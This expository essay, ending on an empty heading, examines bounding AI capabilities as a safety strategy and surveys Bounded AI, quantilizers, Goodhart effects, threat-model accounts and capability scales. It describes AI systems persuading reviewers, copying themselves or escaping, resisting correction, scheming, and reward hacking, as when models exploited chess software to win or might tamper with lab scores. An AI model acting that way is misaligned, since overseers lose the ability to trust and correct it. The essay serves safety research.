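# Bounding AI capabilities along several dimensions as a safety strategy

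## What does it mean to bound an AI's capabilities along several dimensions?

Bounding an AI system's capabilities means setting upper limits on what it can do. Bounding them along several dimensions means limiting several abilities at once, so that a system can be excellent at chemistry, for example, while staying poor at persuading people or breaking into computers. This is a strategy in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of the work in that field concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people actually want from it. A developer who bounds capabilities instead allows that the system's goals may turn out bad, and tries to keep it too weak to do much to achieve them.

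People already reason this way about each other. In *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, Grace (2026) gives the example that a very capable AI might make a less desirable accountant than a human if the client can trust only the human to be incapable of hacking the accounts. The human in this example is still good at accounting and lacks only the ability to hack.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated capability control (limiting what an AI can do) from motivation selection (shaping its goals). He called one form of capability control stunting. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, records his worry that stunting an AI enough to remove the danger may also remove its usefulness. Writers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, worked on a related idea, an AI that carries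 out limited tasks on human orders. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains that such a system needs only the power its tasks require, so its builders could in principle limit it to that level.

In March 2025, *Bounded AI might be viable* (Bagiński and Shovelain, 2025) proposed bounding many capabilities at once, an approach it calls Bounded AI. Bagiński and Shovelain wrote it at Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy. They want a strategy that would still help if no pause or large slowdown in AI progress is coming and nobody learns in time how to make arbitrarily strong AI safe. They say in a footnote that they do not claim either is true.

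Bounding an AI is meant to prevent unbounded optimisation, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi's term for a system steering the world towards some goal with a force whose upper limit nobody can state. The danger is greater if the system is also not interruptible, meaning that people cannot notice and stop it before its effects become unacceptable. A Bounded AI may still have large effects, but only within a chosen domain, and those effects must stay within set limits. The limits are supposed to hold even if the system is working against its overseers.

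The opposite term, Unbounded AI, covers any system for which people cannot justify an upper bound on capabilities low enough to rule out catastrophe. A harmless system might therefore still count as unbounded if nobody has good grounds for saying where its abilities end.

### The two thresholds

For safety purposes, a capability is something a system can do when someone prompts, equips and funds it well, whether or not it usually does so. A chatbot that declines to write malicious software still has that capability if a determined user can get it to comply. A capability profile lists a system's level on each of many capabilities, and each possible profile is a point in a space with one dimension per capability.

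Bagiński and Shovelain place two thresholds in this space. Profiles beyond the first are strong enough to deliver a significant part of the benefits that people hope to get from superintelligence. They use "superintelligence" broadly, so a system can qualify through speed, the number of copies at work, or access to more information than any human could take in, as well as through better thinking. Profiles beyond the second threshold make unbounded, non-interruptible optimisation possible. They call the safe and useful region between the two thresholds the Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities. They conjecture that people can safely get the key benefits of superintelligence from systems that never leave this zone.

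A profile can be written as *p* = (*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ). If *U* is the set of useful profiles and *D* is the set of dangerous ones, the zone is everything in *U* that is not in *D*. The conjecture requires that the zone is not empty, that someone can build systems with these profiles, and that together those systems provide enough benefit to be worth having.

Suppose a drug-discovery system becomes useful at level 8 in chemistry, but becomes dangerous once it has at least level 6 in chemistry and level 5 in persuasion. If the two abilities are always at the same level, the system becomes dangerous at level 6, before it becomes useful at level 8, so every useful system is dangerous. This is Bostrom's difficulty with stunting. If the levels can differ, a system with level 8 in chemistry and level 2 in persuasion is both useful and safe. Bounding several dimensions therefore allows for useful systems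 that a safe limit on a single scale of intelligence would rule out, but only to the extent that real capabilities can vary independently.

Readers of Bostrom's book already disagreed about whether that makes the job easier in practice. *Superintelligence 13* asked them the question, and one commenter argued that having many separate limits makes the right amount easier to find, because a designer can switch a limit on in some contexts and off in others without fine tuning. Another pointed to stimulant drugs, which speed up the whole mind and cause unwanted changes in appetite and mood, and concluded that it is hard to raise some functions of a many-part mind while holding others constant.

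Profiles in the zone will be "spiked", very high on some capabilities and fairly low on others, so each system will be useful in some domains but of little use in others. Matching a general-purpose AI this way will require many specialized systems. *Safe AI should be bounded and multi-agent*, a preprint in the University of Oxford's archive, argues that developers can get competence from a system of several agents while deliberately limiting each agent's capabilities, permissions and resources.

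Bagiński and Shovelain present the zone as a hypothesis. Their open questions include whether it exists at all, how large it is, what shape it has, how to measure it, and how stable it is. A system that starts well inside the zone might cross the upper edge because it learns or modifies itself, because people alter it, or because the conditions around it change.

Their best existing example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has removed real obstacles in biology, and nobody expects it to cause an existential catastrophe on its own. So a system can have great ability in one field and stay well below the danger threshold, and that half of the conjecture seems sound. The other half is harder to support, because the benefit threshold requires a significant share of what superintelligence could offer, and one very good protein predictor provides far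 less than that.

### The four-cell specification

A profile describes abilities, but the harm comes from effects. Bagiński and Shovelain therefore ask for a specification with four cells. Two concern the domain in which the system works: how large can its effects there become, and how readily can people interrupt them? The other two put the same questions about everything outside the domain. The entry in a cell need not be a number. A system counts as a Bounded AI if the four entries together are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. (They leave "unacceptable" loose on purpose, with catastrophe as the central case.)

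The specification applies to the joint system, meaning the model together with its tools, filters, other models and human overseers. The system gains abilities when a developer adds software that lets a question-answering model act on its own, and it loses some when someone monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

The cells depend on each other. The larger the possible effects, or the less sure people are of their size, the stronger the assurance must be that someone can interrupt them. People usually have less control over the outside world than over the domain, so the limits outside should be tighter. Effects inside the domain must therefore have practically no way of spreading out, either because the domain has no connection through which they could spread or because somebody has built a barrier.

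Bounding an AI in this way requires people to understand the domain well. Bagiński and Shovelain therefore concede that Bounded AI cannot take over AI safety research as a whole, because the possible damage is large and the field is poorly understood. They allow that it could still handle subtasks whose results people can reliably check.

Bounding is also difficult in high-risk domains, where the capabilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that can do unacceptable damage. A system that can do little damage poses no catastrophic risk, however useful it is. Well-meaning people will not deploy a system they know can do great damage and little good. When a system can do both great good and great damage, the prospect of benefit encourages unwarranted confidence, and companies guard against the harms they expect within their planning horizon but give too little attention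 to rare and much larger ones. Bagiński and Shovelain consider high-risk domains common, and their examples include self-driving cars, software for life-critical systems, psychotherapy and medical research.

### A laboratory assistant for drug discovery

Their most developed example also comes from medical research. It is an AI assistant that searches for candidate drugs and tests them in glassware or on organoids, small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs. The assistant reads the scientific literature and searches the internet, uses what it finds to decide where to start a computer search for new compounds, and then designs and runs the experiments.

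For this, the AI needs to understand the relevant papers, browse competently, translate what it reads into the terms of a chemical search, and correct faults when an experiment goes wrong. Bagiński and Shovelain rule out two kinds of capability. The AI should not be good at modelling human psychology and social dynamics, which would make it persuasive, and it should not have the computer engineering skill to copy itself or escape from the machines it runs on.

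The risks they list are a reaction that damages equipment and a drug with disastrous consequences. Such a drug could be produced without any intent to harm, because a search that optimizes very hard for an imperfect measure of success tends to find candidates that score well for the wrong reasons. This effect is known as Goodhart's law.

Bagiński and Shovelain give their safety measures as a plain list. Those measures and the forbidden capabilities fit into the four cells roughly as follows.

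| | What limits the effects? | How can people stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | The search favours compounds similar to drugs that people have tested before, and tries them on simulated organs | A trustworthy outside party, either a human or a non-AI program, assesses every experiment before it runs |
| Outside the laboratory | The assistant lacks the skills to persuade people, copy itself or escape | Promising drugs go through full animal and human trials, with deliberate attention to slow or rare harms |

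The safety measures and the capability limits depend on each other. Human review works only if the assistant cannot persuade the reviewer to drop an objection, and a locked-down computer is a good safeguard only if the assistant cannot bypass its restrictions. Bagiński and Shovelain state the general rule that controls added after training work only on a system too weak, in the relevant respects, to get around them. A developer therefore has to choose the controls and the capability limits together.

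The sorting also shows two weaknesses. The forbidden list contains no chemistry, and it could hardly contain any. The knowledge needed to find a medicine is close to the knowledge needed to find a poison, which is what makes the domain high-risk. The bound on capabilities therefore gives little protection against a harmful compound, and safety depends almost entirely on the outside reviewer and the trials. The lower right cell also contains little. Trials can stop a bad drug, but nothing on the list stops the assistant's own actions on the internet, where it has to work. Bagiński and Shovelain do ask for limited and closely overseen communication with the internet in another of their examples, an assistant built into a computer's operating system, and the laboratory assistant would seem to need the same.

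### Good goals, corrigibility and limits

The laboratory assistant's makers bound its understanding of people and computers because they cannot be sure its goals are good. If its goals were reliably good, they could remove the bound. Simon Skade, commenting on the proposal, raised a closer alternative, asking whether this wasn't exactly what work on corrigibility had been about.

LessWrong's *Corrigibility* defines a corrigible agent as one that does not interfere when people try to correct it or repair mistakes they made in building it. But most goals give an agent a reason to interfere. An agent that wants to collect stamps will foresee that if its makers change it to want bottle caps, there will be fewer stamps, which is worse according to its current goal. Corrigibility researchers look for a design in which this reasoning does not lead the agent to resist.

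The reply to Skade was that Bounded AI concerns systems too weak to need full corrigibility. If people can stop a system whether or not it cooperates, its cooperation matters less. Skade answered that MIRI's corrigibility work had also aimed at a limited AI, one just strong enough for a single task that would change humanity's situation for the better. Ideally, such an AI would reason very well in a narrow domain but be unable to reason well about general matters such as how to take over the world. But he added that, with present understanding, "it seems hard to get" the narrow ability without the general one.

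Both sides want a limited system but differ in what they are willing to rely on. The LessWrong entry argues for building agents with no incentive to deceive, rather than agents that want to deceive but can't. It considers it bad policy to run a system that searches for ways to manipulate its makers, even when everyone expects the search to fail. Bounded AI accepts some of that risk, since its limits must hold against a system that is scheming.

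How much risk remains depends on the kind of limit. External restrictions on a system that is good at plotting do not stop it from plotting, whereas a system that cannot model its overseers in any detail has little ability to plot. *Limited AGI*, a 2017 encyclopedia entry by MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky, gives the principle as "don't run the search", rather than ensuring that the search returns the right answer. A bound on capabilities comes closest to meeting the objection when it limits the abilities that plotting requires.

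Even so, a Bounded AI that keeps learning still needs at least some of the work on goals that bounding was meant to make unnecessary. Yudkowsky points out that becoming more capable helps with almost any goal, so a system under a limit will often have a reason to outgrow it. The drug assistant, for example, would get more experiments approved if it understood its reviewer better. Unless its abilities are fixed once training ends, its makers need it not to pursue that advantage. The LessWrong entry calls this property competence aversion and lists it among the open problems of corrigibility.

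Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, the closest predecessor of the drug assistant, describes an AI that understands materials and technology extremely well but may model minds only in a few simple, approved ways. The hope was that many of the worst problems, such as the AI manipulating its programmers, come from detailed models of minds. A commenter raised a more basic objection, doubting that the restriction would make the overall problem much easier. He argued that if a system is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably cause harm in some other way.

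Bagiński and Shovelain partly answer this objection, because they start from the premise that something may well be deeply wrong with the system and that nobody knows how to fix it. But the rest of the objection stands, because forbidding persuasion and self-copying protects people only if a faulty system would do its damage through them. A developer who overlooks one of the ways the system could do damage has bounded the wrong capabilities.

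## Which combinations of capabilities would make optimisation unbounded?

To bound the right capabilities, a developer has to know which combinations would give a system influence over the world that nobody can limit or stop. Adam Shimi, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described this danger in general terms in *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022).

Shimi uses "optimisation" to mean changes in the physical world, not a computer's internal search. Changing the world takes more effort if the target is small or far from the present state, or if the system must reach it with near certainty and then keep the world there. Even unbounded optimisation has finite force, although nobody knows the limit.

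Shimi calls non-interruptible optimisation "atomic". A commenter on the Conjecture post suggested the plainer "non-interruptible", which Bagiński and Shovelain use. In computing, other processes can never observe an atomic operation half finished. Stopping atomic optimisation may be physically possible but impractical.

People design safeguards to withstand a force of known strength, so the safeguards may fail against an unknown one. Shimi compares them to the buttresses that hold up a cathedral's walls. A builder who knows roughly how hard the walls push outwards can make the buttresses strong enough, but if the push has no known limit, no number of buttresses is sure to be enough. Human institutions also rely on known limits. Requiring two managers to approve every large payment gives good protection because few fraudsters can fool both. People are fairly good at manipulating each other,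 but within limits that everyone has learned to expect. If an AI can put any amount of effort into changing someone's mind, nobody can guarantee that the two managers will resist it.

People can survive strong optimisation if they have time to correct it. Cathedral builders, for example, repaired cracks that appeared over decades. Shimi gives three reasons why AI may not leave that much time. First, computers work much faster than their supervisors, and companies have an incentive to remove the slow human step. Second, competition rewards developers who release systems they do not understand, so nobody may be able to tell what a system is doing while it runs. Third, stopping may require an agreement between many companies or countries, each of which can gain by carrying on. Shimi admits that his framing assumes the problem is hard. If AI systems grow stronger slowly enough, people might adapt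 to each new version, though he doubts this will happen.

### How more optimisation can do harm

Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that stronger optimisation always brings more of what people want. In one version, extremal Goodhart, a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the real goal) diverges from that goal because the system has pushed it far outside the range where people saw it work.

Suppose the drug assistant scores compounds on a simulated organ, and its makers have checked the simulation against drugs already in use. A high score is a good sign for compounds similar to those drugs. But a search through billions of molecules will reach compounds unlike any of them, where the simulation may be badly wrong, and it will select the compounds whose scores are raised most by those errors. A weaker search would have stopped at a more ordinary compound with a good score, which might well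 have been a better medicine.

One remedy is to weaken the search on purpose. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the better part of what people would ordinarily do. Let *γ*(*a*) be the probability that a person faced with the task would take action *a*. The quantilizer ranks the possible actions by their proxy score and keeps the top fraction *q*, counting by probability. It then chooses among these in their ordinary proportions, so each has probability *γ*(*a*)/*q* and every other action has probability zero. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. For any cost *c* that is never negative, it follows that

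E[*c* | quantilizer] ≤ (1/*q*) × E[*c* | ordinary actions].

With *q* = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times the ordinary one. If people doing the task have a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer has at most a one in 100,000 chance. The designer does not have to define what counts as a disaster, because the inequality holds for every cost function. A system that takes the highest-scoring action offers no such protection, since that action may be one no person would take.

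The guarantee holds only if ordinary actions are already safe and the designer has an accurate model of them, including the rare ones. The system must also choose its whole plan as a single action. If it makes three separate choices with *q* = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely. Any harm must also be present when one person acts once, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that appears only when a million copies of the system do the same thing.

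The quantilizer also gives up a good deal of performance. Very roughly, *q* = 0.1 gives the work of someone in the best tenth of people, and *q* = 0.001 gives the work of the best in a thousand, at up to a thousand times the ordinary risk. Results far beyond human ability would need such a small *q* that the guaranteed limit on risk would be too loose to be of much use. So although a quantilizer is a clear example of bounded optimisation, it probably could not deliver much of the benefit people hope to get from superintelligence.

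Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs some limit on optimisation even if its developers choose their training objective carefully. They start from a standard result in machine learning, which splits the distance between a trained model and a perfect one into three errors:

excess loss = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

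Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings for the model. Estimation error arises because the model trains on a finite sample of situations, and approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every function. None of these errors can be negative, so the model fits its objective perfectly only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developer wants.

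The effect of strong optimisation depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong. Suppose that one candidate model in a thousand scores ten points through real merit, and one in a hundred scores ten through error in the proxy. A developer who picks a model with ten points will get a bad one about ten times in eleven. If large errors are more common than equally large merits, picking a model with a still higher score makes the odds worse. Maier and colleagues draw on theorems for particular families of probability distributions. Depending on the distribution, optimising the proxy harder keeps helping, stops helping, or does increasing damage to the true goal. They consider the last case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences can be wrong in so many ways.

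Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, had to beat a chess program. Once the models inferred that their opponent was too strong, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. A developer cannot predict when such behaviour will begin, since that would require stating the true goal exactly. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or use models too small to go further.

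This is a better argument for having a limit than for any particular limit, because if the breaking point can't be located, nobody can tell whether a margin is wide enough. Using a smaller model also lowers all its abilities together, which brings back Bostrom's worry about stunting. A bad proxy alone does not cause a catastrophe. Maier and colleagues also mention a program for a boat-racing game that learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of finishing the race. It failed completely at what its makers wanted but endangered nobody. To argue that such failures lead to loss of control, they have to add that the system is an increasingly capable agent that can anticipate and resist human intervention.

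### Three accounts of a dangerous combination

Several writers have tried to list all the properties a system must have before it becomes dangerous in this way. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists three. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what it could achieve by gaining power over people and the environment.

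Carlsmith worries that a system with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness will often have a reason to seek power, because power helps with most objectives. A system without strategic awareness would not notice that reason, one without planning would not act on it, and one without advanced capability might try and fail. A system with all three could work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

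He is assessing an argument for existential risk and does not single out a property to remove. The three properties make up only the first of the argument's six premises, and another is that people will have strong incentives to build systems with all three. He first put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. He treats controlling capabilities as one way to prevent power-seeking, along with controlling objectives and circumstances.

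In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) uses AGI, normally short for artificial general intelligence, to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is broad scope and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. He argues that humans are so effective because they combine all three, and that an AI that combined them at the highest human level could replace people wholesale. An automatic bidder at auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and AlphaGo is highly capable, but only at the game of Go.

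Aguirre would let developers choose which property to leave out, as long as no system has all three at a high level. The permitted systems, which he calls Tool AI, include very capable general systems that only answer questions and very capable agents that work in one field. He accepts that tools can be dangerous, as chainsaws are, and that systems with two of the properties would still be risky and take major efforts to manage.

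*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) names intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent and still have no affordances. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would have one if its makers had counted one type of image double in training.

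Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They propose removing goals, with a system they call Scientist AI. It contains a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. It would have no lasting goals and could only return probabilities. They restrict its affordances as well as its goals because agency comes in degrees, and they want a second safeguard in case the goals are not fully removed.

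| | Carlsmith | Aguirre | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Advanced capability at tasks that bring power | Intelligence | Intelligence, including knowledge and reasoning |
| Acting towards ends | Agentic planning | Autonomy | Goal-directedness |
| Breadth or understanding of the world | Strategic awareness | Generality | Part of intelligence |
| Means of acting | Not a separate element | Part of autonomy | Affordances |
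| What to remove | No single element | Any one of the three | Goals, with affordances restricted too |

All three accounts require great competence directed towards a goal, but they differ over what else is necessary. For Carlsmith, it also matters whether the system understands what power is useful for; for Aguirre, how broad its abilities are; and for Bengio and colleagues, what it can act on.

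Only some of these elements, such as planning and understanding how people gain power, are capabilities. Having a goal is an inclination, and affordances depend largely on the equipment that people connect to the system. The Scientist AI is therefore mainly a proposal about goals. Bounded AI has to limit the other elements, because it allows that the system may have bad goals.

Carlsmith's competence condition is also harder to avoid than it looks, because a system meets it by excelling at any set of tasks that brings significant power. To avoid it, a developer would have to limit persuasion, strategy, engineering and scientific research together. A laboratory assistant capable enough to be useful may well meet the condition through its scientific ability alone, so a bound on such a system would have to limit planning or strategic awareness instead.

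### Can a system acquire the missing element?

If each element is necessary, removing one is enough as long as it stays removed, but the remaining elements might bring it back. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing one of his properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems with little ability to plan ahead, or question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Carlsmith similarly includes "byproducts of sophistication" among the reasons to expect systems with all his properties. Test scores from many models can help show how strongly abilities rise together in training.

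Users can also add what the developer left out. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and reports the result back with the next question. With a goal from the user, the program and the Scientist AI together form an agent, although nobody has changed the model. Since a capability is whatever a system can do when someone equips it well, a model that needs only such a program to become an effective agent already has the capability, and its developer has left out only a piece of equipment.

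Bengio and colleagues reply by proposing a guardrail, a separate copy of the Scientist AI that would estimate how likely each question or answer is to cause harm and block any whose estimated risk exceeds a set threshold. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. This could work well for a company that runs the model on its own computers, but it would do little against someone who had obtained a copy and ran it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures need support from laws and treaties.

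Finally, a system might acquire the missing element through its own actions. A system that has a goal but lacks knowledge or access has a reason to obtain them, while a system without goals has no reason to acquire any. Even an AI on an isolated computer can affect the world through its operators, and if it is persuasive enough, it may talk them into giving it more access. Removing goals therefore protects against the system itself better than restricting access does, but users can easily supply the goals again. Restricting access is the better protection against users, as long as they do not control the equipment.

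To prevent the system from developing goals, Bengio and colleagues want a training objective with only one correct output for each question, so that the system has no room to choose an answer for its effect. But training reaches that single solution only at its optimum, and Maier and colleagues' three errors imply that real training never gets there. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their system would be an approximation. This need not defeat the approach. Slightly wrong probabilities could still mislead people, but they would amount to hidden agency only if the errors consistently favoured some outcome, and someone would have to check for that.

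A safety test should therefore cover the profiles a system could reach as well as its current profile *p*. Let *R*(*p*) be the set of profiles that the joint system could reach from *p* by learning, by persuading someone to give it more access, or through a user adding tools. The system is safe only if no profile in *R*(*p*) is in the dangerous set *D*. The drug-discovery system described earlier has level 8 in chemistry and level 2 in persuasion, and the danger began at level 6 in chemistry combined with level 5 in persuasion. Its current profile is outside *D*, but it fails the stricter test if it could reach level 5 in persuasion by learning from its exchanges with reviewers.

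Defenders of bounding have a good reply, which is that a system needs some abilities to acquire others. A system that is poor at persuasion will have trouble talking anyone into giving it more tools, and one that is poor at computer engineering will have trouble taking them without permission. Bagiński and Shovelain's limits on the drug assistant make the most sense as a way to prevent this, since persuasion and self-copying are dangerous partly because a system could use them to gain the other capabilities. The reply is weakest for learning, because an assistant that has to understand new scientific papers cannot be bad at learning in general.

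A system might also be dangerous with little of one element if it is strong enough in the others. The three accounts instead treat a system as dangerous only when every element is above some level. Suppose, though, that danger depends on the product of three levels and begins at 125. A system at level 5 on each would be dangerous, and so would one at levels 10, 10 and 1.25. If real dangers are like this, a fixed limit on one element stops being safe as the others rise. Access to the world may well work this way, because a very persuasive system needs only a text window to influence its operator.

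### Is any list complete?

There is no agreed list, and some versions are longer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents Carlsmith's argument with situational awareness as a further precondition, meaning that some systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. Even if this is a real requirement, a developer can still rely on Carlsmith's shorter list, because avoiding any system that combines his three properties also rules out any system that has all four. The longer list only adds one more property that a developer could limit.

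A list of dangerous capability combinations is unsafe to rely on if it omits a separate route to catastrophe, such as misuse. Someone who asks a Scientist AI to help design a biological weapon supplies the goal and the ability to act, so the system needs only intelligence to do terrible damage. Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to loss of control and say that misuse needs other measures. Bounded AI cannot limit its claim in this way, because its specification is supposed to rule out unacceptable damage regardless of who intends it.

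A group of systems might also have a combination of capabilities that none of its members has. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow agents could collude. Aguirre wants people to build such groups deliberately, combining limited components into a general and highly capable system, but he requires that people can monitor and strictly control it. In both cases, the list has to apply to the joint system, because checking each model separately would miss the danger.

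Optimisation can be hard to stop partly because of the people around an AI system. Shimi's reasons include the system's speed, but also the failure of companies or countries to agree. In one of his scenarios, unbounded optimisation comes from the structure of an economy, without any single machine having to take over. Even if a developer bounded the capabilities of every model in such an economy, their owners could still compete.

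Shimi's description covers any route to optimisation that is both unbounded and uninterruptible, but it is too general to help a developer choose which ability to limit. The lists are more useful for that purpose, though a system that falls outside one list may still be unsafe in other ways.

### Can optimisation stay inside one domain?

Bounded AI also requires a system's large effects to stay within a chosen domain, which may be difficult even with a modest goal. Shimi imagines an order to produce 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice the current number. Filling the order doesn't require taking over the world. But if the system must be almost certain of reaching the number and of keeping production there, it can always find another risk to remove. It might start with the factory's power supply, then move on to its suppliers and eventually to anyone who could shut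 it down. The system would keep optimising without limit to make the result more certain, long after it had produced enough paperclips.

Many useful domains also lack clear boundaries. Driving reliably enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the world, even though driving looks like a narrow task and, as Aguirre notes, fairly small AI systems can do it with fair reliability. A developer who removed that world knowledge to keep the system narrow would make it a worse driver.

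Both difficulties have good replies. The developer can stop demanding near certainty, for example by accepting a 95% chance of success and fixing the resources that the system may use. A quantilizer applies the same idea to the choice of action. Some domains are also separate enough. AlphaFold needs no knowledge of power supplies or politics, and Aguirre reports that it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues also think that people might operate narrow agents safely if the agents' limited capabilities keep the risk of losing control small enough. They suggest restricting such agents to actions within their domain, and give the example of a robotic apparatus for drug discovery.

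How much a system like that gains by influencing people depends on how its makers define success. If its task is to get a drug approved, the result depends on regulators, doctors and patients, so a strong optimiser has a reason to influence all of them. If its task is to find compounds that do well in a fixed set of laboratory tests, people outside the laboratory don't affect the result, and the system gains nothing by influencing them. Its makers should therefore give it the laboratory task and handle the approval themselves. Even then, the system might alter its scores on the laboratory's computer, since the chess experiment shows that a model may tamper with the record of a game it cannot win. The system would therefore also have to lack the skill or the access to change its own results.

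## How can a bound on several capabilities be written down?

To keep a system from being too persuasive, or too good at tampering with its own results, a developer has to set a maximum level for each capability, which requires a scale to measure it on. Ordinary test scores make a poor scale because they depend on the test as well as the system. For example, adding questions a model can't answer lowers its average score.

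In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) borrow from item response theory, a statistical method for scoring test-takers that accounts for how difficult the questions are as well as how many a person gets right. For an AI system, they draw an agent characteristic curve, which shows the system's chance of success at each level of difficulty. The curve normally falls as tasks get harder.

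They define capability as the area under this curve. One learning program in their paper has an average score of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32. If testers added thousands of tasks that were far too hard for it, its average would fall towards zero, but the area would stay the same because the program never succeeds at those difficulties.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo define generality as how steeply a system's success rate falls as tasks get harder. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond it, while another's success rate falls in a straight line from 100% at difficulty 0 to 0% at difficulty 8. Both have a capability of 4, but the first is more general because it solves all the easier tasks. They concede that this definition ignores how different the tasks are. A program that only plays chess could therefore count as very general, which is not what Aguirre means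 by the word.

These two systems also show why a cap on capability can mislead. At difficulty 6, the system with the sudden drop always fails, but the other succeeds one time in four. Someone who can make ten independent attempts with that system, and can tell when one has worked, will succeed about 94% of the time. A bound therefore has to include a success rate as well as a level, and for serious harms that rate should be low.

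The third measure, control, is about how reliably and deliberately the system behaves, not about people's control over it. Burden and Hernández-Orallo measure it with entropy, which is high when a system might end up in many different states and low when its path is predictable. For an agent *π* in an environment *μ*,

control = *H*ₘₐₓ − *H*(*μ*, *π*),

where *H*(*μ*, *π*) is the entropy of the states the agent visits and *H*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible value. An agent's overall control is the average over environments where it is likely to succeed.

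They illustrate this with a simple grid. An agent moves one cell at a time and must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps. Some cells are pits that the agent cannot leave once it enters. The difficulty of a grid is one minus the probability that a randomly wandering agent would reach the goal. The agent's risk is its probability of falling into a pit, averaged over all the grids.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control means less risk, because an agent that keeps to a successful path has fewer chances to step into a pit. They report no experiment testing this. The argument also covers only the grids where the agent usually succeeds. An agent that took perfect routes on those grids and walked into a pit on all the others would still score highly on control.

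They add that control makes a system safer only if the system's goals are acceptable, and the makers of a Bounded AI do not assume that they are. A system with bad goals does more damage if it is reliable. So a developer who doesn't know whether the goals are good cannot tell whether to set a minimum or a maximum for control.

### Scales for what a task demands

Knowing how difficult a grid is doesn't help us judge how difficult a chemistry question is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales that apply to any written task. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Raters give each task a level from 0 to 5 on every scale, where 5 means "5 or above". Zhou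 and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

As a rule of thumb, a task is at level *l* if at least 95% of random groups of 10^*l* people would contain someone who could do it. The groups have 1,000 people at level 3 and 10,000 at level 4.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale by taking the questions that place no higher demand on any other scale and finding the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and it answered 62% of the questions used for this estimate correctly. Repeating the hardest questions many times would have lowered its average below 40% but left its ability at 4.3. A model at 4.3 still gets some level 5 questions right, because its ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

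Because tasks and systems now have profiles on the same scales, a developer can compare them to predict whether a system will succeed at a task. A system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is too low. A developer could use the same comparison to write down a dangerous combination of abilities. If talking an operator into giving up a password takes level 4 in modelling minds and level 3 in verbal expression, a system that reaches both levels has a dangerous combination, even if nobody has yet seen it steal a password.

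Such predictions are less reliable for newer tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a question's demands whether a given model would answer it correctly. They scored the program by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success by the model above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 15 models, the program averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on whole benchmarks it had not seen. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o, but the 0.88 that Zhou and colleagues report for GPT-4o is the ranking score on familiar questions. A catastrophic task would be unlike anything in a benchmark, so 0.75 is the most relevant figure, and it is too low to justify a safety claim without other evidence.

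The scales also leave out much of what a bound has to limit, including autonomy and persuasion. The scale closest to persuasion covers modelling other minds, and Zhou and colleagues urge caution about those results because they come from only about 300 questions. They designed the method so that others can add scales.

The top of the scale can't be defined by reference to people, since a level 10 task would call for a group of ten billion, more than the world's population. This is less of a problem for bounding, because a cap on a forbidden skill will usually be well within the human range.

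### A bound on three capabilities

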